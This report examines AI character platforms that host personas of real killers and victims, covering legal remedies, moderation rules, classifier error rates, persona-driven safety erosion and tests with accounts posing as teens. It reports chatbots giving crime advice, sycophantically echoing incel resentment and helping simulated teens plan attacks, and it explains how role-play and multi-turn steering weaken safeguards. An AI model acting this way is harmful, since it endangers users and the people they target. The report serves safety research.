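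Defamation law generally protects only the living. In England, as McGlynn and colleagues explain, a claimant must show that a statement referred to her, reached someone else and caused or was likely to cause serious harm to her reputation. Esther Ghey could in principle sue over a character's lies about herself, but not over lies about her late daughter. She would first have to find out what the character had said, which is difficult when conversations are private. A court would then consider how an ordinary reader would understand the words, so an on-screen notice that everything is fiction would probably help the platform.

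Living people in England can also sue a company that misuses their personal data. The law on harassment may apply too, since a single publication on a prominent website can count as a "course of conduct". It is difficult to show that the company knew, or ought to have known, that it was harassing someone, but a clear complaint from the victim should make this easier. In the United States, Florence, who made the chatbots, was charged with cyberstalking and punished, but the platforms were not.

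The families of the dead therefore depend largely on the platform's own rules. A relative who took a photograph might own its copyright, but a copyright claim would remove only the picture and leave the name in use.

### Disney's letter and the speed of removal

Copyright and trademark are much more useful to a company that owns famous characters. Disney sent Character.AI a cease-and-desist letter on 18 September 2025, according to MLex's *Disney sends cease and desist letter to Character.AI* (2025). Disney complained that users would "falsely believe" it had licensed the chatbots. TheWrap's *Disney Hits Character.AI With Cease-and-Desist Over Unauthorized Character Use* reports that it also called them "harmful and dangerous to children". Character.AI took the Disney characters down, though courts have not settled whether the law required it to remove them. Axios' *Scoop* (2025) notes that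 Disney had sued the image generator Midjourney in June and the Chinese firm MiniMax earlier in September, so Character.AI had reason to take the letter seriously.

It is unclear whether Disney got its characters removed faster than the families did. The day they came down is not public, so the wait could have been anything from hours to more than a week. The Crecente character was gone within 90 minutes of the uncle's post. Three of the Setzer characters had disappeared by the time Fortune published its story, about a day after his mother found the first, and Dupré writes that soon after she contacted the company, it deleted the ones she had sent it. All of these families had help from a journalist or a lawyer. How long a family without such help waits after filling in the form is unknown, and Crecente's experience with the form is not encouraging.

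Character.AI responded worst to characters modelled on shooting victims. According to Dupré, it removed only some of those that Futurism had flagged. The number of users a character had reached seems to have made little difference to its removal. Character.AI removed one character with 69 chats within a morning because a well-known journalist was angry about it, while others with far larger audiences had stayed up until a reporter looked for them.

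Disney also got a broader result, because its one letter covered characters from many films and series, whereas the families had to object to one page at a time. Character.AI's spokesperson told Axios that the company wanted to give rights holders tools to create "controlled, engaging and revenue-generating experiences" from their characters. Character.AI filed for bankruptcy a year later, and Dent (2026) named Disney as a possible buyer in *Character.AI just filed for bankruptcy, and former foe Disney may buy it*. Crecente had wanted only to have one character removed, get the records of who made it and have his daughter's name blocked. When he spoke to Business Insider, Character.AI had not told him whether it would block the name.

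## How platforms screen, rank and remove user-made characters

Drew Crecente asked Character.AI to stop anyone from making another character of his daughter. Blocking a name is the earliest step a platform can take. The platform can also act when it publishes a character's page, when it decides whom to show the page to, and when somebody complains. Character.AI told Forbes that its users create hundreds of thousands of characters a day. At that rate, software has to make nearly all of these decisions, so the rules must be precise enough for software to apply.

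### The written rules

Character.AI's rules are short and leave key terms undefined. The guidelines in force in May 2026, reproduced in ConductAtlas' *Prohibited Content*, encourage "bold storytelling" but prohibit "any promotion or depiction of real-world violence". Taken literally, the ban on depiction would cover a lesson on the battle of Gettysburg. ConductAtlas notes that the company never defines where fiction ends and promotion begins. The clause on real people, quoted in ConductAtlas' *Impersonation Prohibition*, bars the use of someone's name or likeness "without permission or outside of permissible contexts", but the guidelines don't define those contexts. A moderator could use these clauses to justify either deleting or keeping almost any character based on a real person. The rules may also change under the platform's new owner, although *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion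 of Section 363 Sales Auction* quotes the chief executive as saying that the buyer is committed to the same safety standards.

JanitorAI's rules are far more detailed. *Real Life Tragedies*, a page last edited in June 2026, prohibits all true crime, including real criminals, real victims and any fictionalised case that is recognisably a real one. It bans victims' families, even in satire. It also bans living politicians, all wars since 1945 and battlefield scenes from the Second World War, so a creator may not publish a scenario that is "just fighting Nazis". The rules for older history are much looser, and the page names Napoleon, Julius Caesar and Genghis Khan as acceptable characters. However, the page bans real dictators "past or present", which conflicts with allowing Caesar, who held the title of dictator.

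JanitorAI's *Harassment* permits characters based on widely recognised celebrities but forbids those based on private individuals. Streamers and influencers don't count as celebrities. Slightly altering a name or adding a disclaimer makes no difference if the person is still identifiable. The ban would cover Jennifer Crecente, Sewell Setzer and the professor whom James Florence stalked partly through chatbots on JanitorAI. How well the company enforces it is unknown. Graphika found violent extremist characters on the site in January 2025, before the latest edits to either page, and nobody seems to have published a similar search since.

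Meta's AI Studio is even stricter about real people. According to Futurism, a character there can't imitate anyone living or anyone who died less than 100 years ago. Meta also bans characters based on known terrorists and mass murderers, religious figures and copyrighted fiction.

Video platforms can also judge context. Google's *Violent or graphic content policies* let YouTube keep graphic footage that has enough educational, documentary or artistic context, and put an age limit on some dramatised violence. This works fairly well because a reviewer can watch the whole video. A character has no fixed content to watch, so an exception for education would mostly protect characters whose creators had written "educational" on the page. The creator of more than 20 young murderer characters on Character.AI had already written this.

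### Five ways to draw the line

A rule about killers can depend on the name, the event, how long ago the crime happened, the tone, or the user's age. These criteria can give different results for the same character, as three hypothetical examples show. A teacher writes Hermann Göring on trial at Nuremberg for her pupils to cross-examine. A true-crime fan writes a detective who hunts Jack the Ripper in 1888 London. A third user writes one of the Columbine gunmen as a gentle boyfriend, on a page that never mentions the massacre. Most people would probably keep the first two and delete the third.

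| Rule | Göring on trial | The Ripper detective | The Columbine boyfriend |
|---|---|---|---|
| No character with a listed killer's name | Blocks | Allows, since the character is the detective | Blocks, if the spelling matches the list |
| No scene from a listed atrocity | Blocks | Allows, unless the list goes back to 1888 | Allows, since the page doesn't mention one |
| No crimes from the last 100 years | Blocks until the 2040s | Allows | Blocks until 2099 |
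| No glorification of violence | Allows | Allows | Depends on the moderator |
| No real killers for under-18s | Blocks, for the very pupils it was written for | May block, for teenagers | Allows, for adults |

The name rule is the easiest for software to apply, but it misses characters named after something else. The character that re-created the Belgrade massacre, for example, had the school's name. An event rule would have caught that character, but it can't catch a romantic role-play that doesn't mention the crime.

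A time limit is a rough proxy for whether anyone is still grieving. It suits the families of recent victims, and it explains why JanitorAI can accept Genghis Khan, who was responsible for far more deaths than any school shooter. But it also blocks characters based on most of the atrocities that students learn about in school.

A rule about tone, such as a ban on glorifying a real tragedy, seems the fairest in principle because it permits characters made for history lessons or detective stories. But a moderator who reads "glorify" narrowly will also allow a boyfriend character based on the tragedy. JanitorAI closes this gap by also forbidding creators to "romanticize" a real tragedy. Even so, a moderator can judge only the tone of the character's page, and the chat may have a different tone.

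Dupré's *Character.AI Restricts Minors from Interacting With Bots Based on Real People* reports that Character.AI appeared to have blocked under-18s from using characters based on famous people, such as Elon Musk and Selena Gomez, and popular fictional characters. An age-based rule like this can protect teenagers if the platform knows which users are under 18, but it doesn't help parents whose dead child has been made into a character.

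None of the five handles all three characters correctly. A name rule with a way to apply for exceptions probably comes closest, because wrongly removing Göring does much less harm than wrongly leaving the boyfriend up. A teacher who loses the Göring character can hand out the trial transcript or ask a general-purpose assistant to play him, but the Columbine families have no comparable remedy.

### Checks at creation

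The simplest automatic check on a newly submitted character is a blocklist. In a statement quoted in TechRadar's *Character.AI institutes new safety measures for AI chatbot conversations*, Character.AI said that it used "industry-standard and custom blocklists", but it didn't describe either. Industry-standard lists are probably collections of slurs, sexual terms and the like that many companies share. If so, somebody at Character.AI would have to think of adding a school shooter's name to the custom list.

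Blocklists that match only exact names miss altered ones. TechRadar's *Why your favorite fictional AI friends are vanishing from Character.AI* describes a purge of characters that Character.AI then promised to add to its blocklists. Harry Potter had mostly disappeared, but a "Harold Putter" was still available. The software can also look for near matches, but this produces more false positives. Even exact matching produces some. One of the killers Futurism found in 2026 has such a common name that blocking it would also block characters based on harmless people who share it.

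The creators of characters modelled on killers frequently used full names, though, so altered spellings don't explain why those characters stayed on the platform. When Futurism again found a character modelled on the Sandy Hook gunman in March 2026, either his name was still not on the list or the company had checked only new characters against it. The second mistake would be easy to correct, since checking existing characters against the list would take very little staff time.

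Platforms can also check pictures, using software that reduces a known photograph to a digital fingerprint and looks for the same fingerprint in new uploads, whatever name the creator has typed. This method is good at recognising images like the Uvalde gunman's mirror selfie. Character.AI's public statements on screening mention blocklists but not images, so it is unclear whether the company tried it.

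A text classifier can go further than a list, because it judges the whole description. Wei and colleagues built one to predict which characters would give unsafe answers. After putting a set of harmful questions to 200 characters on each of 16 platforms, they used a language model to label each character's traits, such as job, personality and relationship to the user, and trained the classifier on those labels. Its F1 score, which combines the share of unsafe characters it finds with the share of its alarms that are correct, was 0.81 out of a possible 1. The score would probably be lower across a whole catalogue, because Wei and colleagues left out characters that were neither clearly safe nor clearly unsafe.

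The larger problem is that such a classifier learns to look for traits that predict unsafe answers, and so can miss characters that are objectionable because of whom they imitate. Villains and members of criminal gangs gave unsafe answers at rates more than 15 percentage points above their platform's average, while characters who liked the user or had been victims of something did slightly better than average. Based on these traits, the classifier would rate a Columbine shooter written as a loving boyfriend, or the ghost of a murdered child, as safer than an ordinary pirate. It may well be right about how they would answer a harmful question, but that doesn't address the objection to them. In slides for a talk on the study, Wei adds that many characters are supposed to be unsafe in some respect, so a platform that removed everything the classifier flagged would lose its fictional villains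 first.

The text on a character's page can also mislead. Dupré found Character.AI characters whose descriptions advertised skill in "suicide prevention" but whose role-plays romanticised suicide. A classifier that saw only the description would have approved them, as would a hurried human reviewer.

### One day's characters

Suppose a platform receives 200,000 new characters a day, the low end of what Character.AI described, and one in 10,000, or 20 a day, imitates a real killer. A good classifier that catches 90% of these and wrongly flags only 0.5% of the rest would catch 18 and miss two. It would also wrongly flag about 1,000 of the other 199,980 characters.

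So if a classifier finds nine killers out of ten, about 98% of its alarms are still false because killers are so rare. The true proportion of killers may be even lower. Graphika's count would imply one in 60,000 for Character.AI, which would make the daily total three or four killers with the same 1,000 false alarms.

Deleting every flagged character would annoy about 365,000 innocent creators a year. Having a person review each one for a minute would take 17 hours a day, or two or three people's shifts. That is affordable and would save most of the 1,000 harmless characters flagged each day. Reviewers would still not see the two characters a day that the classifier misses, which add up to 730 a year.

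Making the classifier stricter adds a lot of review work. If a stricter setting catches 95% of killer characters and wrongly flags 2% of harmless ones, each day the platform finds one more killer character but has to review about 3,000 more harmless ones.

Checking popular characters is a better use of the staff, because a few characters attract most of the attention. If 1.6% of new characters eventually become popular, as in Lee and Joseph's sample, staff would have 3,200 characters to review each day, which would take about seven people a full shift at a minute per character. These reviews would catch characters that the classifier had passed. If characters based on killers are as likely as any others to become popular, staff would review only about 12 of the year's 730 missed characters, but those 12 would probably account for most of the conversations. Reviewers would have seen the Columbine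 character with 157,400 chats early on, but they would never have seen the Jennifer Crecente character, which had 69.

Instead of showing every new character by default, a platform can show users it knows are minors only the characters that a person has approved. Reviewing 10,000 characters at five minutes each takes about 830 hours, or a week's work for 21 people. These users would then see a killer character that the classifier missed only if a reviewer also made a mistake. They would have a much smaller catalogue, but teenagers registered as adults would still see the full one.

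Character.AI uses "both automated moderation and human review", according to the guidelines quoted in ConductAtlas' *Automated Moderation and Human Review Disclosure*. The guidelines don't specify how many people do this work or which characters they see.

### Review before publication

Meta reviews characters before anyone other than their creator can use them. According to Meta's *AI Studio Handbook* (2024), a creator who wants to share a character with close friends or with everyone submits it to a review queue and is later told whether it has gone live. Characters set to "Only Me" do not go through this queue. If the creator edits a published character, the approved version stays up until Meta approves the new one, so creators can't get a harmless character approved and then change it without review.

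This design is sensible, but it didn't keep out characters that broke Meta's own rules. NBC found characters on Meta's platforms based on Adolf Hitler, Taylor Swift, Justin Bieber, Jesus and Muhammad. According to Futurism, Meta replied that it had removed the characters and was improving its detection. A human reviewer would recognise Hitler within seconds, so either a person approved these pages or, more likely, software did most of the reviewing.

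Staff can also bypass a review queue, or may never be subject to one. Reuters' *Meta created flirty chatbots of Taylor Swift, other celebrities without permission* describes characters made by a Meta employee, one of which cast the user as an 18-year-old peasant girl sold into sex slavery. The employee's characters had drawn more than 10 million interactions in total. Meta said they were part of product testing, and removed them shortly after Reuters began trying them out.

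Reviewing every character before publication would take a great deal of labor at a company the size of Character.AI. Spending ten seconds on each of 200,000 characters a day would take about 556 hours, or 70 people working eight-hour shifts every day of the week. Ten seconds is enough to check a name, a picture and a greeting, but far too short to check a long definition.

### Search, recommendation and the email

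An operator can keep a character online without promoting it. It can leave the character out of its public index, as Character.AI did with some celebrity characters, or return no results when someone searches for a killer's name.

Recommendation systems usually rely on users' behaviour. People who open one character modelled on a killer tend to open others, so the system learns to offer them together without any information about what they depict. This would explain why Character.AI's home page began suggesting such characters after Futurism, posing as a 14-year-old, had opened a few. Ranking by popularity can also promote unsafe characters. Wei and colleagues found that the most popular characters gave more unsafe answers than randomly chosen ones on 13 of the 16 platforms, and the difference was statistically significant on eight of these, including Character.AI. They propose attaching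 safety labels to characters so that users can filter search results, but warn that a system which infers users' tastes could amplify harmful material.

In the clearest case of promotion, Futurism received an email in early 2025 at the address it had used for the 14-year-old's account. The subject line, "Vladislav Ribnikar sent you a message", used the name of the Belgrade school, and a blue button led to the re-enactment of the massacre there.

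Dupré mentions that the account had briefly opened this character some weeks before, during the earlier investigation. The email was therefore probably an automatic attempt to bring back a lapsed user, and a teenager who had never opened the character might not have received one. The incident is weaker evidence about ordinary teenagers than the headline suggested, but it is still strong evidence about the company. Character.AI chose to send such emails, worded as if a character were writing to the user, and evidently did so without checking what the character was or the recipient's stated age. In the month of the first investigation, it had announced new safety features, designed especially for teenagers, across "nearly every aspect" of the platform.

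A platform can choose how many characters it promotes, so the usual excuse that no company can inspect hundreds of thousands of new characters a day doesn't apply to promoted characters. If a platform drew its recommendations and emails only from a pool of 5,000 characters approved by a person, ten reviewers could check the whole pool in about a week, at five minutes per character.

### Reports, removal and re-creation

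User reports are a poor way to find characters modelled on killers. The users most likely to come across one are searching for it and don't want it deleted, and the victims' relatives, who have the strongest reason to complain, mostly don't use the site. So the reports that led to deletions came from journalists, who sent Character.AI batches of characters that it then removed.

Suppose a newspaper sends the platform in the invented example a list of 20 characters portraying killers, and the platform deletes them all within the hour. Because the check hasn't changed, it still misses two such characters a day, so 20 new ones will replace them in ten days. The creators of the deleted characters also still have their accounts, their photographs and probably their text.

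Character.AI could have done more. According to ConductAtlas, its guidelines allow it to issue warnings and suspend accounts as well as remove content, and it had said that it would add removed characters to its custom blocklists. JanitorAI threatens to terminate accounts immediately for content that supports terrorism. Acting against the account is particularly effective here because people who create characters modelled on killers often make many of them. A moderator who checks a creator's other pages after one report may find 20 more, including any that the classifier missed.

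The account with 24 killers that Futurism found in 2026 also gives some idea of how weak the screening was. If Character.AI's screening had caught 90% of such characters, the creator would have had to submit about 240 to get 24 online. It is much more likely that the creator submitted a couple of dozen, under the killers' own names, and that the platform accepted nearly all of them.

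## Why a character may act out violence that an assistant would refuse

The page for Captain Tam, the invented ferryman, could pass every check, and he could still hold a knife to a passenger's throat ten minutes into a chat, in a scene his creator never wrote. The model generates the scene line by line from the character's definition, the user's messages and its own training, any of which can make violence more likely.

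### How a definition changes the next line

The model continues a prompt by estimating which words are likely to come next. Suppose a passenger tells Tam that she won't pay. If the prompt describes a helpful assistant, the most likely continuation is a polite reply about ticket prices. If it describes a gruff old sailor, grumbling becomes more likely. If the creator has added that Tam once drowned a man over a fare, a threat becomes more likely even if the creator never asked for violence, because men like that make threats in the stories the model learned from.

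*The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) describes safety training as teaching a model to play one particular character, a helpful, honest and harmless assistant. The researchers had three open models play 275 roles, from consultant to leviathan, and recorded the models' internal activity, meaning the numbers a model computes as it writes. The roles differed most in how closely this activity resembled that of the default assistant.

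The next experiment tested whether this distance affects safety. A model answered a harmless question in character, then received one of 440 harmful questions. The further the first answer was from the assistant, the more often the second was harmful, with a moderate correlation of 0.39 to 0.52. Roles close to the assistant very rarely led to harmful answers. However, a demon gave more harmful answers than an angel, although both were about equally far from the assistant. Leaving the assistant role seems to remove some of the protection against harmful answers, but how often they occur also depends a good deal on the character.

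A character's reply also depends on what the user writes. In *The Rise of Darkness*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that villains are most prone to unsafe replies when the user's message fits the villain's story, a match they call "risk coupling". For example, the Joker may answer a question about bombs with real instructions because bombs are part of his story.

On real platforms, characters give unsafe answers much more often than assistants do. Wei and colleagues put 5,000 harmful questions to characters on each of 16 platforms and got unsafe answers to 65.1% on average, against 17.7% for ten general-purpose models. They chose difficult questions, so neither figure is a rate for ordinary chats. The unsafe rate was just under 39% on the safest platform and about 80% on the worst, while every general-purpose model stayed below 25%. Criminal characters talked nastily and also gave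 advice on fraud and other real crimes.

Personas can't explain this whole gap, because the platforms also use different models. In *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users*, Liao, Lim and colleagues (2026) had simulated users in a suicidal crisis talk for 20 turns to each of three Character.AI characters. At least five instances of harmful behaviour, such as encouraging the user's plan, occurred in 85% of conversations with a best friend character, 87% with a bully and 93% with a therapist. Among general-purpose assistants, the figure was 17% for GPT-5.5 and 10% for Claude Sonnet 5, but 83% for Grok 4.3.

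The test covered self-harm, not violence towards others, but it suggests that the model and the operator's settings can matter more than the persona, and that deleting every villain character from a platform would leave much of the problem in place.

### Training for role-play and agreement

Most character platforms train an existing model further to stay in character and refuse less. Tang and colleagues tested the effect of such training by adding dialogue from 21 villains to a small model's training data, varying its share from zero to half. As the share rose, the model got better at imitating its characters and worse on tests of offensiveness and bias. *Beware of Your Po!* (2025) also found that role-play training weakens safety, especially for villainous or extreme characters. The largest model it tested had 9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), so the effect might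 differ in the much larger models now common.

Allowing a character to produce sexual content may also make it more likely to produce violent content. On every platform that separates adult characters from others, Wei and colleagues found that the adult characters gave more unsafe answers, even though the count excluded adult content. The difference was statistically significant on five platforms. The researchers also suspect that platforms accept a low refusal rate because refusals drive users away.

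Developers also reward models for replies that people like, and people tend to like agreement. This trains models to tell users what they want to hear, which is known as sycophancy. A persona can increase it, and *Too Nice to Tell the Truth* (2026) examines how an agreeable personality does so in role-playing models.

*Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations* (Juneja and Lomidze, 2026) shows how a chatbot's agreement becomes dangerous. In the study, Replika talked with nine simulated users, including a man from the incel subculture, whose members blame women for their lack of relationships. About 91% of Replika's 1,674 replies supported users or mirrored what they said. When a user said they intended to do something risky, 72% of the supportive replies were harmful. In the scenario where the incel described a violent fantasy, 31% of all replies were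 harmful, though this seems to be only about five of 16. When he expressed resentment of women, Replika told him that women never consider "the impact their choices have on guys like you".

Only 79 of the 1,674 replies set a boundary or changed the subject, and one of those 79 was harmful. In the same test, 36% of Character.AI's replies were harmful, compared with 15% of Replika's.

These results complicate the finding by Wei and colleagues, based on single questions, that characters who like the user are slightly safer than average. A character based on a Columbine gunman and written as a devoted boyfriend may refuse a blunt request more often than a villain would, but still agree with everything an angry teenager tells him over an evening.

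### What happens in a long chat

Instructions can lose influence even while they remain in the prompt. According to research reviewed in *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026), models can depart noticeably from their instructions within eight rounds of conversation. A likely reason is that the instructions make up a shrinking share of the text the model processes. For example, after 200 messages of pirate role-play, an operator's two sentences about avoiding gore are a small part of that text.

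The user's own messages can also move a story toward violence. If the passenger shoves Tam and Tam shoves back, both shoves are in the prompt. A knife is more likely to appear next in a story that already contains a fight than in one about ticket prices. Each step may be small, and the story can reach an ending that neither the user nor the creator planned.

*CompanionSafe* (Liao, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how often ten models playing companions behaved unsafely as conversations grew longer. A simulated user pressed for harmful behaviour in 1,300 invented situations, covering 13 kinds of harm that included physical aggression. On average, 9.8% of one-turn conversations were unsafe, rising to 19.7% at three turns, 25.1% at five and 28.1% at seven. The rate varied widely between models. At seven turns, it was 5.4% for GPT-5.6 Luna and 57.9% for Qwen3-32B.

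In 84% of the unsafe seven-turn conversations, the first reply was safe, so a one-reply test would have missed the failure. About 56% of these conversations had become unsafe by the third reply, 28% became unsafe at the fourth or fifth, and 16% at the sixth or seventh. New failures became rarer as the chat went on, so the results don't show models getting steadily worse. Longer conversations failed more often largely because the model had more chances to fail.

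Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025), in *Persistent Personas?*, gave seven models personas such as the vampire Lestat and kept the conversations going for over 100 rounds. At the start, the models answered harmful questions more often with a persona than without one. As the conversations went on, the models drifted back towards their default behaviour and refused more harmful questions.

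The content of the chats most likely explains the difference. The long conversations with Lestat consisted of interview questions and ordinary tasks such as planning a trip, with a harmful question only at the end. In *CompanionSafe*, the simulated user pushed throughout. Lu and colleagues also found that a model's distance from the assistant depended mostly on the user's latest message. Coding questions kept the model close to the assistant, while emotional disclosures moved it away. A long chat is therefore probably less dangerous in itself than one in which the user spends an hour steering towards violence.

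An operator can counter drift by repeating instructions. *ContextEcho* (2026) tested 23 models in long coding sessions and found that restating the instructions largely restored the intended behaviour. Role-play differs from coding, but the same method should be easy to try there. The operator does have to choose which instructions to repeat, because restating only the character definition would keep Tam convincingly menacing while the safety rules had less and less effect.

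### How a character can refuse

A model can refuse without leaving the story. For example, a character named Tam might lower the knife and mutter that he's too old for prison. This barely disrupts the user's immersion, but it works badly for a character defined as merciless, and a user in real trouble may take the refusal as just another line of dialogue.

The model can instead change the plot, for example by having a storm hit the ferry or the harbour police come aboard. A user who only wanted excitement may not notice, but one who wanted the stabbing can immediately steer the story back to it, and the model then has to keep redirecting the plot.

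The clearest option is for the model to drop Tam's voice and tell the user that it won't continue the scene, or ask whether she is all right. This is also the option that irritates users most when the concern is misplaced, so an operator that wants people to keep chatting has a reason to use it rarely. In one companion chat in *AICompanionBench* (2026), a chatbot grabs the user by the hair, the user types "STOP", and the chatbot asks whether it should stop. A chatbot should end the scene immediately after a message like that.

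Lu and colleagues tried a more technical approach, keeping the model's internal activity within the range typical of the assistant. In adversarial tests, this cut harmful replies by nearly 60% without lowering scores in mathematics, general knowledge, following instructions or emotional intelligence. However, they did not measure how well the restrained models could play other characters. Character platforms sell that ability, so they might have to reserve the method for conversations that have already become worrying.

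### Why checking each message isn't enough

A platform needs classifiers for both the user's input and the model's output, because a user can type "Go on, Tam" and receive a description of a stabbing, or type a threat against a real person and receive a harmless joke. But each message may look acceptable without the ones before it, since "Do it now" could refer to stabbing someone or to untying a boat.

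Even a good filter will probably miss something in a long violent chat. Suppose it misses 2% of the replies that break the rules, and that each miss is independent of the others. Its chance of catching all of 100 such replies is 0.98 multiplied by itself 100 times, or about 13%. The chance of at least one miss is therefore:

1 − 0.98^100 ≈ 87%

Only rule-breaking replies count here. A chat with five of them would have about a 10% chance of a miss.

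Real misses aren't independent. If a filter fails to recognise a piece of nautical slang for stabbing, it may miss every reply in which Tam uses it. In the extreme case, where a filter misses either all the violations in a chat or none, the chance of any miss falls from 87% to 2%, but a user whose chat has misses sees all 100 violations. The simple calculation also leaves out how users react to the filter. Someone who asks for a new reply after every blocked one gives the filter more chances to fail.

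False positives accumulate in the same way. A filter that blocks 1% of harmless replies has a 63% chance of interrupting a harmless chat of 100 replies at least once.

Existing filters are far less accurate than in this example, at least on companion chats. *CompanionSafe* tested three widely available safety classifiers on conversations that ended just before or just after the first harmful reply. When given the paper's own list of harms, the best classifier was right 60% of the time. Labelling every conversation unsafe would have been right 62% of the time. A classifier trained on such conversations for the paper reached 74%, and Claude Sonnet 5, a general-purpose model asked to act as judge, reached 72%. The test was deliberately difficult, since the safe and unsafe examples often differed by a single reply, but a filter on a character platform has to detect the same small differences.

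A platform can also run a classifier on the whole conversation to detect that the shouting led to a shove and then to a knife. This takes more computing, because rechecking an entire 100-message chat after every message means processing 5,050 messages instead of 100. Checking after every tenth message reduces the total to 550, but a violent scene could then run for nine messages before the next check. Whole-chat checks also mean closer surveillance of conversations that users think of as private.

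A simpler measure is to end a chat after an hour or require a break, which caps the number of replies and interrupts an escalating scene. No published study seems to have tested whether such session limits reduce violent content. In *CompanionSafe*, most failures came within three replies, so an hour's limit would not have prevented those failures. Limits may be more useful against all-night conversations than against violence, and a user can usually resume the story afterwards.

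### Stricter settings for younger users

A classifier usually produces a score, and the operator decides how high it must be before the system blocks a reply. On a scale from 0 to 1, a platform might block replies to adults at 0.8 and replies to teenagers at 0.5. Teenagers would then see less violence but also lose more scenes that are harmless, including some no darker than the novels they read at school.

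Khoo, Chua and Shong (2025) built *MinorBench*, one of several benchmarks for what a model should tell a child, after some pupils misused a chatbot in a middle school. They tested whether six models refused unsuitable requests from children and found that the results varied substantially with the operator's instructions. This matters for character platforms, where the model receives a creator's text alongside those instructions.

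In *Safe-Child-LLM*, Jiao, Murali and Afroogh (2025) separate children aged 7 to 12 from those aged 13 to 17. They tested eight families of models, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and reported "critical safety deficiencies". *SproutBench* (2025) covers 20 types of risk and goes beyond refusal to assess whether a reply suits the child's age and is good for their development. That seems a better aim for fiction, since a model that refused every frightening story would do well on a refusal test but be useless to a 15-year-old who likes horror.

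Newer results show that developers can do much better. *CAREBench* (2026) tested seven leading models on risks such as grooming and emotional dependency, and averaged the results over three runs. Claude Fable 5 gave unacceptable replies to 2.3% of the prompts and GPT-5.4 to 58%. GPT-5.5 did significantly better than GPT-5.4.

Good scores on these benchmarks are weak evidence of how characters will behave, because the benchmarks mostly test how an assistant answers questions. *The Age of Curiosity Meets the Age of AI* (2026), which surveys the field, describes one benchmark, KORA, that simulates longer conversations with children of different ages and compares a model's default behaviour with its behaviour when told it is talking to a child. None of these benchmarks seems to measure how a pirate character responds when a 14-year-old asks it to stab someone in a role-play. A comparison like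 KORA's, with Tam in place of the assistant, would be more useful to a character platform.

### The case for dark fiction

Stories can call for violence, so a model that portrays it in one has not failed. A pupil who questions Macbeth about Duncan's murder should get a murderer's answer, and a detective story needs a murder. Even Wei and colleagues, whose results are the most damning for the platforms, don't want to eliminate all unsafe conversations. They write that a world of only inoffensive characters "would lack depth".

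Safety training already makes models worse at some kinds of fiction. In *Too Good to be Bad*, Yi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) had leading models play 800 characters, divided equally among heroes, flawed but decent people, egoists and villains. The average score for faithfulness to the character fell from 3.21 for heroes to 2.62 for villains. The sharpest drop came between flawed people and egoists, so the models had trouble with ordinary selfishness as well as with evil. They often replaced subtle manipulation with crude aggression, which means a model can play a villain less convincingly without making the character less violent.

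Personas can also make models refuse requests they should allow. Luz de Araujo and colleagues found that models refused harmless questions, including questions about fictional people, more often with a persona than without one. On a character platform, a model could refuse to discuss its character's past.

Tang and colleagues suggest a way to resolve part of the conflict. In their second version of the Joker scene, the Joker talks about his philosophy and motives but gives no instructions. The story loses nothing, because readers want to know why he does it and whether he will succeed, and hardly any of them need instructions that work.

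### Telling a story from a plan

In a role-played siege at an invented school, blood, fear and even sympathy for the attacker reveal little about the user. A real, named target is much more worrying. If the user gives the target a full name and describes a recent grievance, rather than writing only "the head teacher", the target is probably a real person. Software can rarely confirm this, because an ordinary person's name looks just like an invented one, but it can check whether the user has complained about the same person outside the role-play.

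A real place alone is a weaker sign that a violent scene is more than fiction, because novelists often set murders in real cities and a frightened pupil might set a scene in her own school. A real place combined with a real person and a date is harder to explain as fiction.

Some questions also have answers that would work in real life. The plot may require Tam to own a gun without requiring accurate advice on how to get one. If the answer would be just as useful without Tam and the ferry, the platform can refuse to give it without deciding what the user intends, because accurate instructions are as dangerous in a novelist's chat as in an attacker's.

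Rehearsal is harder to detect because the user may not ask for any information. Someone who keeps replaying one attack, with small practical changes and less and less plot, may be preparing to carry it out, trying to master a fear, or just enjoying the scene. A classifier would need to compare several chats to detect the repetition, and no published benchmark seems to test how well any system distinguishes rehearsal from fiction.

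Real plans are so rare that nearly all automatic alarms would be false, and banning every flagged user would punish mostly writers and worried teenagers. A more sensible first response is for the chatbot to step out of character and ask plainly whether the person and the plan are real. Some users will lie, but the question takes an innocent user only a few seconds to answer, and the answer gives a human reviewer more information than the fiction did.

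### Disclaimers

Other platforms often carry general notices like Character.AI's, which Wei and colleagues consider "not very effective". They cite research on trigger warnings, which may not reduce distress and can make people more anxious beforehand. That research wasn't about chatbots, so it is only indirect evidence. No study seems to have tested whether these notices change how teenagers use violent characters.

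A notice has no effect on Tam's next line if it appears only on the screen and not in the model's prompt. A notice also does not make dangerous instructions less accurate. "Treat everything it says as fiction" is, if anything, bad advice about a character that has just explained a real crime correctly.

Wei and colleagues propose replacing the general notice with safety labels, which might warn of toxic language or defamation. But a label warning of violence would give some 14-year-olds a reason to open the chat.

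## Tests with accounts posing as children and teenagers

Researchers can't ethically ask real 13-year-olds to discuss murder with a chatbot, so adults open accounts posing as children and record the replies. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH) and CNN ran the best-known test of this kind on violence, and found the Uvalde character during the same investigation. In November and December 2025, their researchers questioned ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Microsoft Copilot, Meta AI, DeepSeek, Perplexity, Snapchat's My AI, Character.AI and Replika. They published the results on 11 March 2026.

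### The CCDH and CNN study

The researchers invented two 13-year-old boys, one in Virginia and one in Dublin, and wrote nine scenarios for each, with four questions per scenario. Hart's *Chatbots encouraged ‘teens’ to plan shootings in study* lists school attacks, political assassinations, the killing of a healthcare executive and bombings among the scenarios. In an example from Gizmodo's *AI Chatbots Are Mostly Helpful When Planning Public Acts of Violence*, the boy asks how to make bullies regret what they did to him, and then who the most famous school shooters are. He then asks for a map of a named high school and a place to buy a gun.

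The last two questions would look fairly ordinary on their own if an adult asked them, so the test mainly measured whether a chatbot connects a request with what the user wrote a minute earlier. The researchers also planted clues such as racist remarks and incel vocabulary, according to Security Management's *For Violent Attackers, AI Chatbots Prove Dangerously Helpful*.

The testers ran each of the 18 scenarios twice on every chatbot and scored 720 answers, or 72 per chatbot. That is two answers per conversation, presumably those to the two requests for help. The published percentages fit a total of 72 answers per chatbot. For instance, Claude's 68% refusal rate is 49 answers out of 72.

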